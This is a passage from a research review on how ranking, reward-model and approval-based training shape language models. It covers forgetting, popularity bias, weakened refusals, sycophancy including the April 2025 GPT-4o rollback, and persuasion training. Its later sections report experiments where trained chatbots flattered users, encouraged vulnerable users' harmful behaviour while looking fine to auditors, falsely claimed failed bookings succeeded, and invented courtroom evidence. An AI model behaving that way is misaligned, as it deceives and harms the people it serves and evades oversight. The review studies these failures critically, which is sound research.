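| 1B, toys | 35.7 | 15.6 | 31.0 | 6.6 | 4.4 |
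| 1B, beauty | 35.7 | 15.7 | 30.5 | 6.1 | 3.9 |
| 4B, sports | 57.0 | 15.6 | 47.9 | 3.6 | 2.6 |

Averaging restored between two-thirds and four-fifths of the lost benchmark performance but reduced recall by about a third. Without averaging, the 4B model lost its benchmark performance as completely as the smaller model did, even though it was four times the size and started with much higher scores.

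The ordinary runs used an unusually high peak learning rate of 0.02, which allows large changes to the weights at each step. The averaging runs used 0.001, so the lower rate may have caused some of the benefit. But the lower rate alone did not preserve the model's abilities. When Verma and colleagues kept that rate and set a very loose limit on how far the weights could move, the benchmark score still fell to 15.8.

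The method also had a major drawback in document search. When Fu and colleagues applied it to Qwen3-0.6B, the 0.7 per cent limit kept perplexity at 43 but reduced Recall@10 from 0.639 to 0.198.

### When the training mix includes general data

Mixing general text and reasoning problems into recommendation training can also reduce forgetting. *Reasoning over Semantic IDs Enhances Generative Recommendation* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 68.5 per cent to 0.6 per cent after training on Amazon purchases and on translating between product codes and titles. Adding richer product descriptions to the training raised it only to 3.3 per cent, but adding general reasoning data as well raised it to 54.3 per cent. The general data also improved the recommendations.

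Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, preserved more general ability in a model with 8 billion weights. The *OpenOneRec Technical Report* (2025) says the company's engineers mixed in general data and later trained the model to match the original Qwen3-8B on general questions. The model still solved about 96 per cent of the GSM8K maths problems, but its score fell from 72 to 53 per cent on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and from 86 to 79 per cent on a test of following instructions. The report suggests that the general data were not varied enough. If so, an ability may survive mainly when the training data happen to include tasks that use it, and a maths test alone would overstate how much general ability the model kept.

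The *OneReason Technical Report* (2026) reports that a later model also built on Qwen3-8B kept its general abilities on four benchmarks. Narrow training therefore risks severe forgetting, but learning to recommend does not make it inevitable.

The most dramatic results come from small models and aggressive training. Fu and colleagues' models had 0.6 to 1.7 billion weights, and Verma and colleagues' had up to 4 billion. Both groups updated all the weights, and neither tested the common alternative of training a small set of added weights. Fu and colleagues' highest learning rate was also 25 times the rate Kuaishou used in its main stage of training. These experiments show how quickly forgetting can happen, but they don't provide a reliable estimate of how much a large commercial model would lose under gentler training.

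### Forgetting compared with a new preference

Training leaves an imprint only if it gives the model a new preference, meaning that the model consistently favours some items or answers over others. Forgetting only makes a model worse at something it could do before. The forgetting experiments show that training on item codes can affect an unrelated task such as school maths, but they measure ability, so they don't show whether the model's preferences changed.

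Suppose researchers show a model hundreds of pairs of books, varying the order within each pair, and ask it to choose between a bestseller and an obscure book that fits a reader's request equally well. If the original model picks the bestseller 60 per cent of the time and the trained model does so 75 per cent of the time, the training may have strengthened its preference for popular items. If the trained model picks the bestseller 50 per cent of the time, it may have become less biased, or it may have lost so much ability that it is choosing at random. The researchers could distinguish these cases by including pairs in which one book is plainly unsuitable.

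A change in behaviour can also reveal an older tendency. If recommendation training erased an assistant's habit of giving balanced advice, the model might revert to what it had learned in pretraining. Its answers would then change in a consistent direction even though the purchase data had taught it no new preference.

Preventing forgetting also complicates such a test. Fu and colleagues' penalty keeps the model's text predictions close to the original model's on prompts that include requests for advice and lists. The penalty would counteract any new preference that appeared in such text, just as it counteracts forgetting. A model trained with it could therefore show no imprint when ordinary recommendation training would have left one. Mixing in general data constrains the model less directly, but it could also weaken a preference.

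Recommendation training changes which information a model relies on within its task. *Does LLM Focus on the Right Words?* (2025) measured this by hiding parts of the input and recording how much the output changed. Before fine-tuning, the task description and the user's past choices had about equal influence. Afterwards, the description had 4.69 times as much influence on toy purchases and 6.58 times as much on clothing purchases. The trained model therefore gave relatively less weight to the user's past choices, which resembles learning a shortcut. Similarly, Myntti, Kanerva and colleagues found in *Your Prompt Should Do More* (2026) that embedding-based retrievers often match texts by similarity even when the instruction asks for a different relation. Both effects appear while the model is selecting items, and neither study tested ordinary conversation.

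### Popular items in ordinary conversation

Click and purchase data contain far more examples of popular items than of obscure ones, so a bias toward popular items is one of the most likely effects of recommendation training. Two searches of recent preprints found no study of whether tuning a language model on clicks or purchases makes it favour popular items in ordinary conversation.

Models without such tuning already show signs of a popularity bias. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) used OLMo, a language model whose pretraining text is public, to count how often that text mentioned various entities. The model's judgments of which entities were more popular followed these counts more closely than popularity on Wikipedia. A model can learn what is popular from pretraining alone, so one that recommends a famous product after training on purchases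 may have already favored it before.

*Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) reports that every model family tested preferred famous wrong answers to less famous right ones. In the hardest test, where all three wrong options are more popular than the right one, the correlation between answering correctly and the popularity of the chosen option ranged from −0.76 for the Phi family to −0.95 for Falcon. These figures overstate the evidence for a preference, because with these options a model that guessed at random would also tend to produce a negative correlation.

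Language models also do better on popular items when they act as recommenders. In one comparison in *The Mental World of Large Language Models in Recommendation* (2025), less popular items made up 15.4 per cent of the correct predictions and 40.0 per cent of the wrong ones. In another, the shares were much closer, at 38.6 and 44.5 per cent. This bias is in accuracy on the recommendation task itself, and some of it may reflect how much information the model has about each item.

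The missing study could use an existing design. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) measures how instilling one behavioural tendency in a model changes its other tendencies. Researchers could train a model on purchase data and measure the same kind of changes, including changes in how it chooses between popular and obscure items.

### What harmless fine-tuning does to refusals

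Many kinds of fine-tuning on harmless data make a language model more willing to help with harmful requests. If a model trained to rank products showed this change, that alone would not show that commercial data had taught it to put sales above safety.

In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on two general question-and-answer datasets, neither of which contained safety-related questions. After fine-tuning, both models fulfilled a substantially larger share of 440 unsafe requests, such as requests for help with crimes, whichever dataset they were trained on.

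To test whether fine-tuning itself was responsible, Fraser and colleagues had the Llama model write its own answers to the same questions and trained it on those. This weakened its refusals much less than training on the original answers did, and on one dataset the model briefly became safer. The newness of the content or format therefore seems to matter more than fine-tuning itself. Item codes are about as new as training data can be, since the model has never seen them.

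The fine-tuning task matters as well. Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, trained a Llama 2 model to refuse harmful requests and then fine-tuned copies of it on ordinary tasks. The copy trained on maths problems gave unsafe responses to 66.0 per cent of harmful requests, compared with 46.4 per cent for the copy trained on computer code and 6.2 per cent for the copy trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative.

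Alssum and colleagues treat this loss as a form of catastrophic forgetting. Their evidence is that mixing in a few hundred of the earlier safety examples, and training the model to keep its earlier outputs on them, brought all three figures below 1 per cent. If the maths problems had taught the model a lasting preference for helping with harm, so few examples would probably not have removed it.

Neither group trained a model to rank, and a search of preprints found no study that measured refusals after recommendation training. Such training could affect refusals as much as maths training or as little as training on film reviews. To attribute a change in refusals to ranking, researchers would need a control model trained on equally unfamiliar data without the ranking objective. For example, they could train a second copy on the same product codes after shuffling which purchase belonged to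 which customer. Shuffling doesn't change how often each product appears, so a test for a popularity preference would also need a version in which every product appears equally often.

The researchers would also need to repeat each training run, because a gap of a few percentage points between two single runs could easily be due to chance. In one of Fraser and colleagues' experiments, models that differed only in their random starting settings fulfilled between 73 and 82 per cent of the unsafe requests.

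## Preference rankings and the habits of AI assistants

AI assistants such as ChatGPT write answers and rarely sort lists, but developers still train them with a ranking objective through reward models. This training uses ordinary text instead of item codes, so an assistant can learn a bias from the ranking and still write and reason well.

### From comparisons to an assistant

Developers show people a prompt with two answers and record which one they prefer. They then take a language model, change its output to a single score, and train it to give the preferred answer in each pair the higher score. The usual loss comes from the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

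P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

loss = −ln P(the answer the person chose)

If the reward model scores A at 2 and B at 1, it gives A a 73 per cent chance of being preferred. The loss is then 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if they chose B. This is the same pairwise loss as in the marked-documents example, so training favours learning shortcuts in the same way.

The reward model then helps train the assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains ChatGPT. Its engineers fine-tune a pretrained model on examples of ideal responses and then use reinforcement learning. The model writes several responses to a prompt, one or more reward signals rate them, and training makes the higher-rated responses more likely.

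Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the result that ideal training of this kind would reach:

new probability = starting probability × e^(β × reward) ÷ Z

Z makes the probabilities add up to 1, and β is larger when the penalty is weaker. Suppose an assistant gives a candid answer 80 per cent of the time and a flattering one 20 per cent of the time, and the flattering answer scores one point higher. Training raises the share of flattering answers to 40 per cent if β is 1 and to 83 per cent if β is 3. If flattery starts at 1 per cent, it reaches only 17 per cent with β at 3. If both answers get the same score, their shares don't change, so a tendency from pretraining survives wherever the reward doesn't depend on it.

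### Surface features that reward models overvalue

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested how far reward models rely on five features of an answer: length, list-like structure, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery). These features tend to occur together in ordinary answers, since a long answer is also more likely to contain a list. To isolate each feature, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to exaggerate it, then rewrite the result to remove it. In one example of added jargon, "healthy blood pressure" became "hemodynamic homeostasis". The researchers compared the two rewritten versions with each other so that side effects of rewriting would appear in both.

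The separation of style from content was imperfect. For example, to make a vague answer specific, GPT-4o had to explain one point in more depth, which changed the content too.

For each feature, the researchers prepared 100 pairs and took the majority vote of three people on each. They scored the same pairs with four open reward models, all trained on the Skywork collection of comparisons. The reward models gave the longer answer the higher score in 60.1 per cent of pairs, while people preferred it in 33.7 per cent. For jargon, the figures were 47.5 and 20.9 per cent. The models' scores conflicted with the majority vote on more than half the pairs that tested jargon or vagueness. The two matched most often on structure, which both strongly favoured. Across all five features, they conflicted in 39.4 per cent of cases.

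Reward models favoured the sycophantic answer slightly less often than people did, but disagreed with people on about 41 per cent of those pairs. The totals can be similar despite this disagreement if the models and the people favour sycophancy in different pairs. Three general language models asked to judge the answers directly picked the sycophantic one roughly 75 to 85 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for people. Developers often use such models as judges in place of human raters.

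The training data offer a partial explanation. In a sample of 2,500 Skywork comparisons, when only one answer was structured as a list, it was preferred 65.5 per cent of the time. When only one contained jargon, it was preferred 54.4 per cent of the time, far more often than in the controlled pairs. Jargon in ordinary answers probably accompanies things people do want, such as expertise, and the labels used to train a reward model don't record which of the two led to the preference. Across the controlled pairs, the features had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's.

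Bharadwaj and colleagues then trained the reward models further on examples designed to break these associations. They took comparisons in which neither answer had the feature, added it to the rejected answer, and kept the label. They made between 500 and 1,000 such examples for each feature. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

| Feature | Change in how often the exaggerated answer won | Change in disagreement with people | 95% interval for the change in disagreement |
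|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

Average disagreement fell from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent, and the models' scores on a standard reward-model benchmark barely changed. Only the improvements for vagueness and jargon were clearly larger than chance. The correction teaches a model that the feature is always bad, so it does not help when people like the feature, as with lists, or when the model already favours the feature less than people do, as with sycophancy.

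The search-model experiments left open how a bias learned from ranking responds to further training. In these reward models, training on about a thousand examples that consistently penalised jargon or vagueness removed much of the bias towards them. This doesn't show how long the bias would last under balanced or unrelated training. The researchers also did not train an assistant with the corrected models, so any effect on an assistant's habits is untested.

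### Values that survive preference training

A reward model begins as a language model, and Christian and colleagues found that it keeps some of that model's leanings. They studied two groups of words from a dictionary that psychologists use to analyse language. Agency words concern individual goals, such as "freedom", "success" and "ability". Communion words concern relationships with other people, such as "love", "family" and "friendship".

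The researchers start with a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A reward model scores possible one-word answers, which in the fullest version include every token in its vocabulary. The researchers then sort the answers by score and compare the median ranks of the agency and communion words. Because the method scores every available word, it doesn't depend on which answers a model happens to generate.

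The researchers tested ten leading reward models, each built on either Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama, with 54 versions of the question. Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than Gemma-based models did. The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing. The difference was moderate, at about 0.4 standard deviations. Llama-based models still had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens, with averages of 3.7 and 2.3, compared with 5 and 0 for Gemma-based models.

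The same difference appeared in the language models underneath, both before and after instruction tuning. To find the words that most separate two language models, Christian and colleagues calculated

difference = ½ × (p + q) × (ln q − ln p)

where p and q are the probabilities that Gemma and Llama, respectively, give to a word. The first factor keeps words that neither model would ever say from dominating the list. If p is 0.1 and q is 0.6, the difference is 0.63. Across 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models, "Freedom" always scored higher than "Love", and the gap generally grew with model size.

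These comparisons involve finished models whose training may have differed. Christian and colleagues therefore trained their own reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma model, with identical data and settings. On about 77,000 Skywork preference comparisons, the gap between the two narrowed for the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. With another dataset, which they cut to sizes between 13,000 and 106,000 comparisons, more data narrowed the gap further, and it took roughly 100,000 comparisons to remove most of it.

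A third model, Alibaba's Qwen, favoured communion words even more than Gemma did. It still differed from Llama after 106,000 comparisons, and the gap appeared to widen slightly during training on Skywork.

The longest-lasting difference, between a Llama-based and a Gemma-based reward model from other developers, remained large after more than 630,000 comparisons. But those developers had added a term to the loss to preserve the language model's ability to generate text, and that term may also have preserved the model's leanings. This result therefore does not show that the gap would persist after 630,000 comparisons of ordinary Bradley–Terry training.

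All these results concern one-word answers. They show that reward models inherit a preference from pretraining. Christian and colleagues expect this preference to affect assistants trained on the models' scores, but they did not train any to test this. The preference may persist because few comparisons depend on whether an answer emphasises freedom or friendship.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

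In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was sycophantic. OpenAI said the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and more recent data. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial separately, but together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It said user feedback can favour agreeable responses and had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes the mistake more generally as focusing too much on short-term feedback.

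The warning signs before release were weak. OpenAI's automated tests of behaviour looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but the release checks included no test for sycophancy, and the company decided to go ahead. The user trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same proxy used in the new reward signal, so a model that had learned to please raters would tend to do well in the trial too.

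OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday, it had concluded that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, and it said this change reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

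The episode is a case report rather than an experiment, because OpenAI changed several things at once and published no comparison with a model that lacked only the new feedback signal. OpenAI also gave no rates of sycophancy before and after. The rollback can't show whether the sycophancy would have persisted without the signal, since it replaced the updated weights too. Still, the account comes from the people with access to the training records, and it describes a plausible way for a proxy to change an assistant used by 500 million people a week.

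### How sycophantic recent models are

Simple counts of agreement exaggerate sycophancy, because an assistant ought to agree with a user who is right. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) counted only inappropriate agreement, in which a model fails to challenge a claim that needs correction or qualification. They wrote 3,298 messages designed to invite such agreement, labelled each claim's validity in advance, and had a language model grade the replies. Its grades matched the majority of three human labellers on 92 per cent of 299 test items.

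Across 14 models, the rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18 to 47.88 per cent, so training an assistant does not inevitably make it highly sycophantic. The models spanned several generations and included GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not the newest systems. The average rate was 34.2 per cent when the user seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0 per cent when the user seemed open to it.

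Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message raised inappropriate agreement in every model tested, by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference. The weights were the same with and without the profile, so a model's sycophancy depends on its prompt as well as its training.

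A model's sycophancy also depends on how people access it. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, compared four models in their consumer apps and through the programming interfaces that researchers normally use. The apps were generally more sycophantic, so most published tests may understate what the public sees. In one large exception, DeepSeek judged the same conflict as told by each side and cleared both storytellers of blame in 82.3 per cent of cases through the programming interface, compared with 43 per cent in the app.

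Several measures of sycophancy are also affected by politeness. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) reports that human replies scored higher for sycophancy when they were rewritten to engage more with the other person's view, even though the replies' conclusions stayed the same. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, avoid this by scoring agreement and empathy separately over ten-turn conversations. The eight models they tested tended either to give way to the user or to become cold and dismissive when told to prioritise accuracy.

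### Whether preference training causes sycophancy

The usual explanation for sycophancy is that people reward answers that agree with them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found only modest support for this in three datasets of human comparisons. Raters preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in one dataset, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third. This margin was often largest when the user was right. For invalid moral claims, it was +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers, and −2.3 in Community Alignment, which recruits raters from five countries. The choice of raters and instructions can therefore reverse the incentive to agree.

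The effect of a weak incentive can still grow during training. In a separate experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained copies of a small Llama model on scores from an AI judge. For each of 20 values, such as supportiveness, the judge rewarded one copy for the value and another for its opposite. The average gap in inappropriate agreement between the two groups rose from 0.3 percentage points after 10 training steps to 3.0 after 1,000. The researchers had picked values likely to produce sycophancy, and 20 random values gave mixed results, so the experiment shows that the mechanism exists but not how common it is.

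*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) followed three open models through training and tested each on three benchmarks. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Most of the sycophancy was already present after supervised fine-tuning. Preference training may still have contributed indirectly, because much of the fine-tuning data was written by other AI models that had been through it.

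*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger effect in OLMo 3, one of the same three models. After the model answered a factual question correctly, the researchers objected, for example by telling it to acknowledge its mistake. The model switched to a wrong answer 12 per cent of the time before preference training and 32 per cent afterwards. The training used direct preference optimisation, which needs no separate reward model and makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

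In half the comparisons, a large Qwen model wrote the preferred answer and a small one wrote the rejected answer. The large model happened to be 22.5 times as sycophantic as the small one. Training on these pairs alone produced a sycophancy rate of 35 per cent. When Blank and colleagues swapped the labels to prefer the small model's answers, the rate fell to 0.6 per cent. Both runs used the same prompts and answers, so this is strong evidence that the direction of the ranking caused the difference.

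Almost none of the data showed a user challenging an answer. Only 11 of about 260,000 comparisons involved a factual correction by the user, and in those the model was not giving in to a false claim. OLMo 3 therefore learned its habit of giving in from ranked answers to other kinds of prompt. The higher rate also remained stable through the next stage of training, which rewards answers that a program can check. This is stronger evidence of an imprint than anything in the search experiments, because the bias appeared on a different task and survived further training. However, it survived only one later stage, and nothing in that stage is known to have penalised giving in.

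*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) explains some of the conflict by separating two behaviours in 13 versions of open models. The first is deferring to a claim in the prompt, such as a professor's opinion that the answer is B. Every base model already did this, and later training almost always preserved the order of which sources influenced the model most. The second is abandoning an answer when the user replies, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Base models mostly kept their answers, while the versions with later training gave them up more often at every level of confidence.

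Sycophancy doesn't come from preference training alone. In Tülu 3, it was strongest after supervised fine-tuning, and preference training reduced it. In OLMo 2, it grew at every stage. The comparisons used in preference training may be one reason for such differences. Blank and colleagues more than doubled Tülu 3's sycophancy by replacing its comparisons with pairs from the large and small Qwen models. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proposes a constraint for cases where the ranking does favour agreement. The trained model should agree with users no more than the starting model did, while staying as close as possible to the model that ordinary training would produce.

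## Language models trained to win sales, votes and engagement

Preference training rewards an assistant for answers that raters like. Developers can also reward a model for getting people to do things such as buy a product, vote for a candidate or like a post. Testing on real audiences is slow and expensive, so researchers often use another language model to simulate the audience.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) used simulated audiences to train two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Both became more persuasive, and in most cases they also produced more deceptive or inflammatory text.

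### Contests before a simulated audience

The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon descriptions of electronics, campaign statements from the biographies of US congressional candidates, and social media posts from news articles. El and Zou used 1,024 source texts of each kind for training and another 1,024 for testing. The prompts instructed the models to write persuasively but stay faithful to the source.

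For each source text, the model wrote two versions. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 people, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. As each person, it wrote its thoughts on the two versions and chose one.

The simpler method trained the model to produce the version that most of the audience preferred, along with the reasoning that had led to it. The other method, text feedback, also trained the model to predict the thoughts of all 20 people. If someone wrote that the mention of battery life had convinced them, the model could learn which part of the pitch worked, which it could not learn from the person's choice alone.

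Each trained model then competed against its untrained version. The table shows by how many percentage points the trained model's share of the votes exceeded 50 per cent.

| Model and training | Sales | Elections | Social media |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, winners only | +0.08 | +2.41 | +5.44 |
| Qwen, winners and comments | +0.52 | +3.04 | +7.51 |
| Llama, winners only | +6.26 | +4.16 | +2.82 |
| Llama, winners and comments | +5.93 | +4.87 | +2.43 |

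El and Zou also tried to train GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which rejected the election data as unsafe but accepted the sales and social media data.

They tested one of the models on people. Participants recruited online saw pairs of pitches for 49 products, one by the untrained Llama and one by the Llama trained on winners and comments. The trained model's pitch won 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2 per cent, close to its 55.9 per cent with the simulated audience. The significance test treats the choices as independent, but only 38 people made them, about 24 each, so the result is less certain than the reported p-value of 0.00016 implies.

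### What the probes counted

GPT-4o checked the test messages for harmful content by answering five yes-or-no questions, which El and Zou call probes. The table shows the percentage of messages it flagged.

| Probe | Qwen, untrained | Qwen, winners only | Qwen, winners and comments | Llama, untrained | Llama, winners only | Llama, winners and comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation, sales | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
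| Populism, elections | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 |
| Disinformation, elections | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| Unsafe encouragement, social media | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |
| Disinformation, social media | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |

The populism probe checks for charged phrases such as "the system is broken". The misrepresentation probe tests whether a pitch recommends or excuses conduct that would probably count as unfair or deceptive under US consumer law. In one example, the trained model wrote in its pitch that a watch case was silicone, although the product description didn't specify a material.

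The disinformation probes flag quantitative claims missing from the source. They count a correct figure as disinformation if the model remembered it from elsewhere, and they miss false claims without numbers. One article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing, and a trained model's post said 80.

Human annotators checked 20 messages for each probe. They agreed with GPT-4o on 18 for four of the probes, and on 16 for unsafe encouragement. Samples this small cannot rule out a false-alarm rate of 1 or 2 per cent, which would matter for probes that flag only 1 or 2 per cent of messages.

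### The headline figures

The largest figure in the paper's abstract is a 188.6 per cent rise in disinformation on social media. It comes from the Qwen model trained on winners and comments, whose disinformation rate rose from 1.66 to 4.79 per cent, or from about 17 to 49 of 1,024 posts. The abstract gives this rise relative to the small starting rate, but gives the gain in votes in percentage points. For Qwen, votes rose by 7.5 percentage points and disinformation by 3.1.

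Some of the abstract's comparisons also combine results from different models. The abstract pairs a 6.3 per cent increase in sales with a 14.0 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but the 14.0 per cent rise came from the Llama model that also learned from comments. The sales increase came from the Llama model trained only on winners, whose misrepresentation rate rose by 5.7 per cent. For elections, the abstract pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's rises in disinformation and populism.

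Both training methods made Llama's social media posts more popular, even though its disinformation rate fell by 15 per cent with one and 29 per cent with the other.

The flagged messages explain little of the models' success. Even if the trained Qwen's flagged posts had won every vote, they would account for at most 2.4 of its 7.5 points. In the human test, a misrepresentation rate of 2.6 per cent would mean about one flagged pitch among the 49, so the trained Llama probably persuaded people mainly in other ways.

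Some of the harm may not come from the audience's choices. When Qwen was trained only on the winning versions, its misrepresentation rate rose from 0.91 to 1.43 per cent, although it gained almost no votes. The increase is about five extra pitches, so it could be chance. Fine-tuning a model on its own writing could also have caused it, whichever version the audience preferred. El and Zou report no control model trained on randomly chosen versions, which would help to separate these explanations. Blank and colleagues used a similar control for sycophancy by swapping the preference labels.

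Competing models can also make false claims without being trained to win. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) reports that, in a simulation not designed to provoke misalignment, 12.6 per cent of 2,583 emails between trading agents were misaligned, mostly because they made false factual claims.

### A different simulated audience

El and Zou repeated the training with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether each person lived in an urban or rural area. The models' gains in votes were mostly as large as before or larger, but the changes in harmful content were less consistent. The table shows the average relative change across both models and both training methods.

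| Probe | Audience with biographies | Audience with demographic profiles |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation, sales | +29.1% | +18.0% |
| Populism, elections | +9.8% | +19.3% |
| Disinformation, elections | +25.4% | 0.0% |
| Unsafe encouragement, social media | +22.1% | −5.7% |
| Disinformation, social media | +71.1% | +9.2% |

With the second audience, disinformation on social media rose on average only because it rose by 77 per cent for Qwen trained on winners and comments. It fell in the other three cases. The evidence is stronger for populism and misrepresentation, which rose on average with both audiences. But GPT-4o-mini made the choices for both audiences, so its preferences could have influenced both sets of results.

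### The same task before and after training

All five probes scored the models on the task they had trained on. The products, candidates and articles were new, but the prompts still asked for text that would win sales, votes or likes. The experiment therefore shows what kind of writing wins over this audience, but not whether the change in the models lasts or carries over to other tasks.

Like the feed that promotes outrage, these models may simply be succeeding at a badly chosen objective. El and Zou ran neither of two tests that could reveal an imprint. Researchers could ask the trained Qwen for a neutral summary of each article, without mentioning likes, and count the invented numbers. They could also train it further on unrelated text and run the original probes again.

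### Training on users' approval

A year earlier, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a chatbot on approval from simulated users and tested it more widely. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training. In each round, the simulated users rated their conversations with the chatbot, and the researchers trained it to imitate the highest-rated ones and avoid the lowest-rated ones.

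In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist about temptations such as drinking or theft. In another, they asked for help with a booking but couldn't see that the booking tool had failed. The other settings involved political questions and advice on whether to try something harmful.

Within a few rounds, the therapist was encouraging users to give in to their temptations, and the booking assistant was claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. This shows that training on approval can quickly override a model's earlier safety training. However, the researchers designed the simulated users to reward such behaviour, so the experiment cannot show how often real people would reward it.

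Williams and colleagues then made only some of the therapy chatbot's users exploitable. The chatbot could read notes that described these users as gullible or dependent and the others as independent. Even when only 2 per cent of users were exploitable, it learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while giving everyone else appropriate advice. At that rate, an auditor who sampled 100 users at random would find only about two whom the chatbot harmed. The chatbot also learned to target exploitable users when the notes did not call anyone gullible.

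Adding general safety data did little to reduce the harm, even when it made up three-quarters of the training examples. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but the chatbot could still learn harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that passed the filter. After filtering, the booking assistant stopped lying about failed bookings and instead talked users out of booking, for instance by questioning whether the weather was good enough for the trip.

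The harmful behaviour carried over from one kind of temptation to others, and often to other settings. This partly meets the test of transfer to a new task, although users in those settings would also have rewarded the behaviour. The chatbot's scores on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity often barely changed, and they did not change at all when 2 per cent of users were exploitable. Adding safety data improved some scores without removing the harm. A general benchmark can therefore miss a bias that appears only with certain users. Harmful behaviour also emerged in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion weights.

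### Tests of honesty on unrelated questions

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, tested whether training on simulated approval affects a model's honesty elsewhere. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct play a therapist and fine-tuned it on the 10,000 conversations that simulated users found most satisfying. They varied the share of users who were biased towards harmful choices, then tested the model on DeceptionBench, which checks whether a model's final answers contradict its beliefs and reasoning.

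The model's deception rate was 26.9 per cent before training. It rose to 27.9 per cent after training with no biased users, 30.5 per cent with 10 per cent biased users and 36.5 per cent when all users were biased. Training on satisfaction alone therefore hardly changed the rate, and the kind of answer that satisfied users mattered more.

Hu and colleagues emphasise the increase with 10 per cent biased users, but the benchmark has only about 180 questions, so the increase amounts to roughly six more deceptive answers. With 20 per cent biased users, the rate of deceptive answers was lower, at 28.8 per cent. The increase when all users were biased is more convincing evidence that a change learned from approval can carry over to unrelated tasks.

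*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a similar experiment on larger open models, including Gemma-3-27B and Seed-OSS-36B. Biased feedback again made the models more dishonest, particularly after supervised fine-tuning.

### Inventing evidence in a simulated courtroom

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, found much larger increases in false claims than El and Zou did. They trained small Qwen3 models to act as prosecutors in cases from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, which made invented evidence easier to identify. The model had three turns to persuade a simulated juror, and its reward was

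reward = final belief in guilt − initial belief in guilt + 0.1 × format score

The format score rewards replies that follow the instructed layout. If the juror's belief rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the main part of the reward is 0.8, whether the prosecutor cited real evidence or invented a witness.

Over 100 training steps with a sceptical juror, the model with 4 billion weights went from raising the juror's belief by an average of 0.49 to raising it by 0.86. Its invented claims rose from about one per case to more than six. The trained model invented evidence in nearly all cases when the juror was sceptical and in 73 per cent when the juror was neutral.

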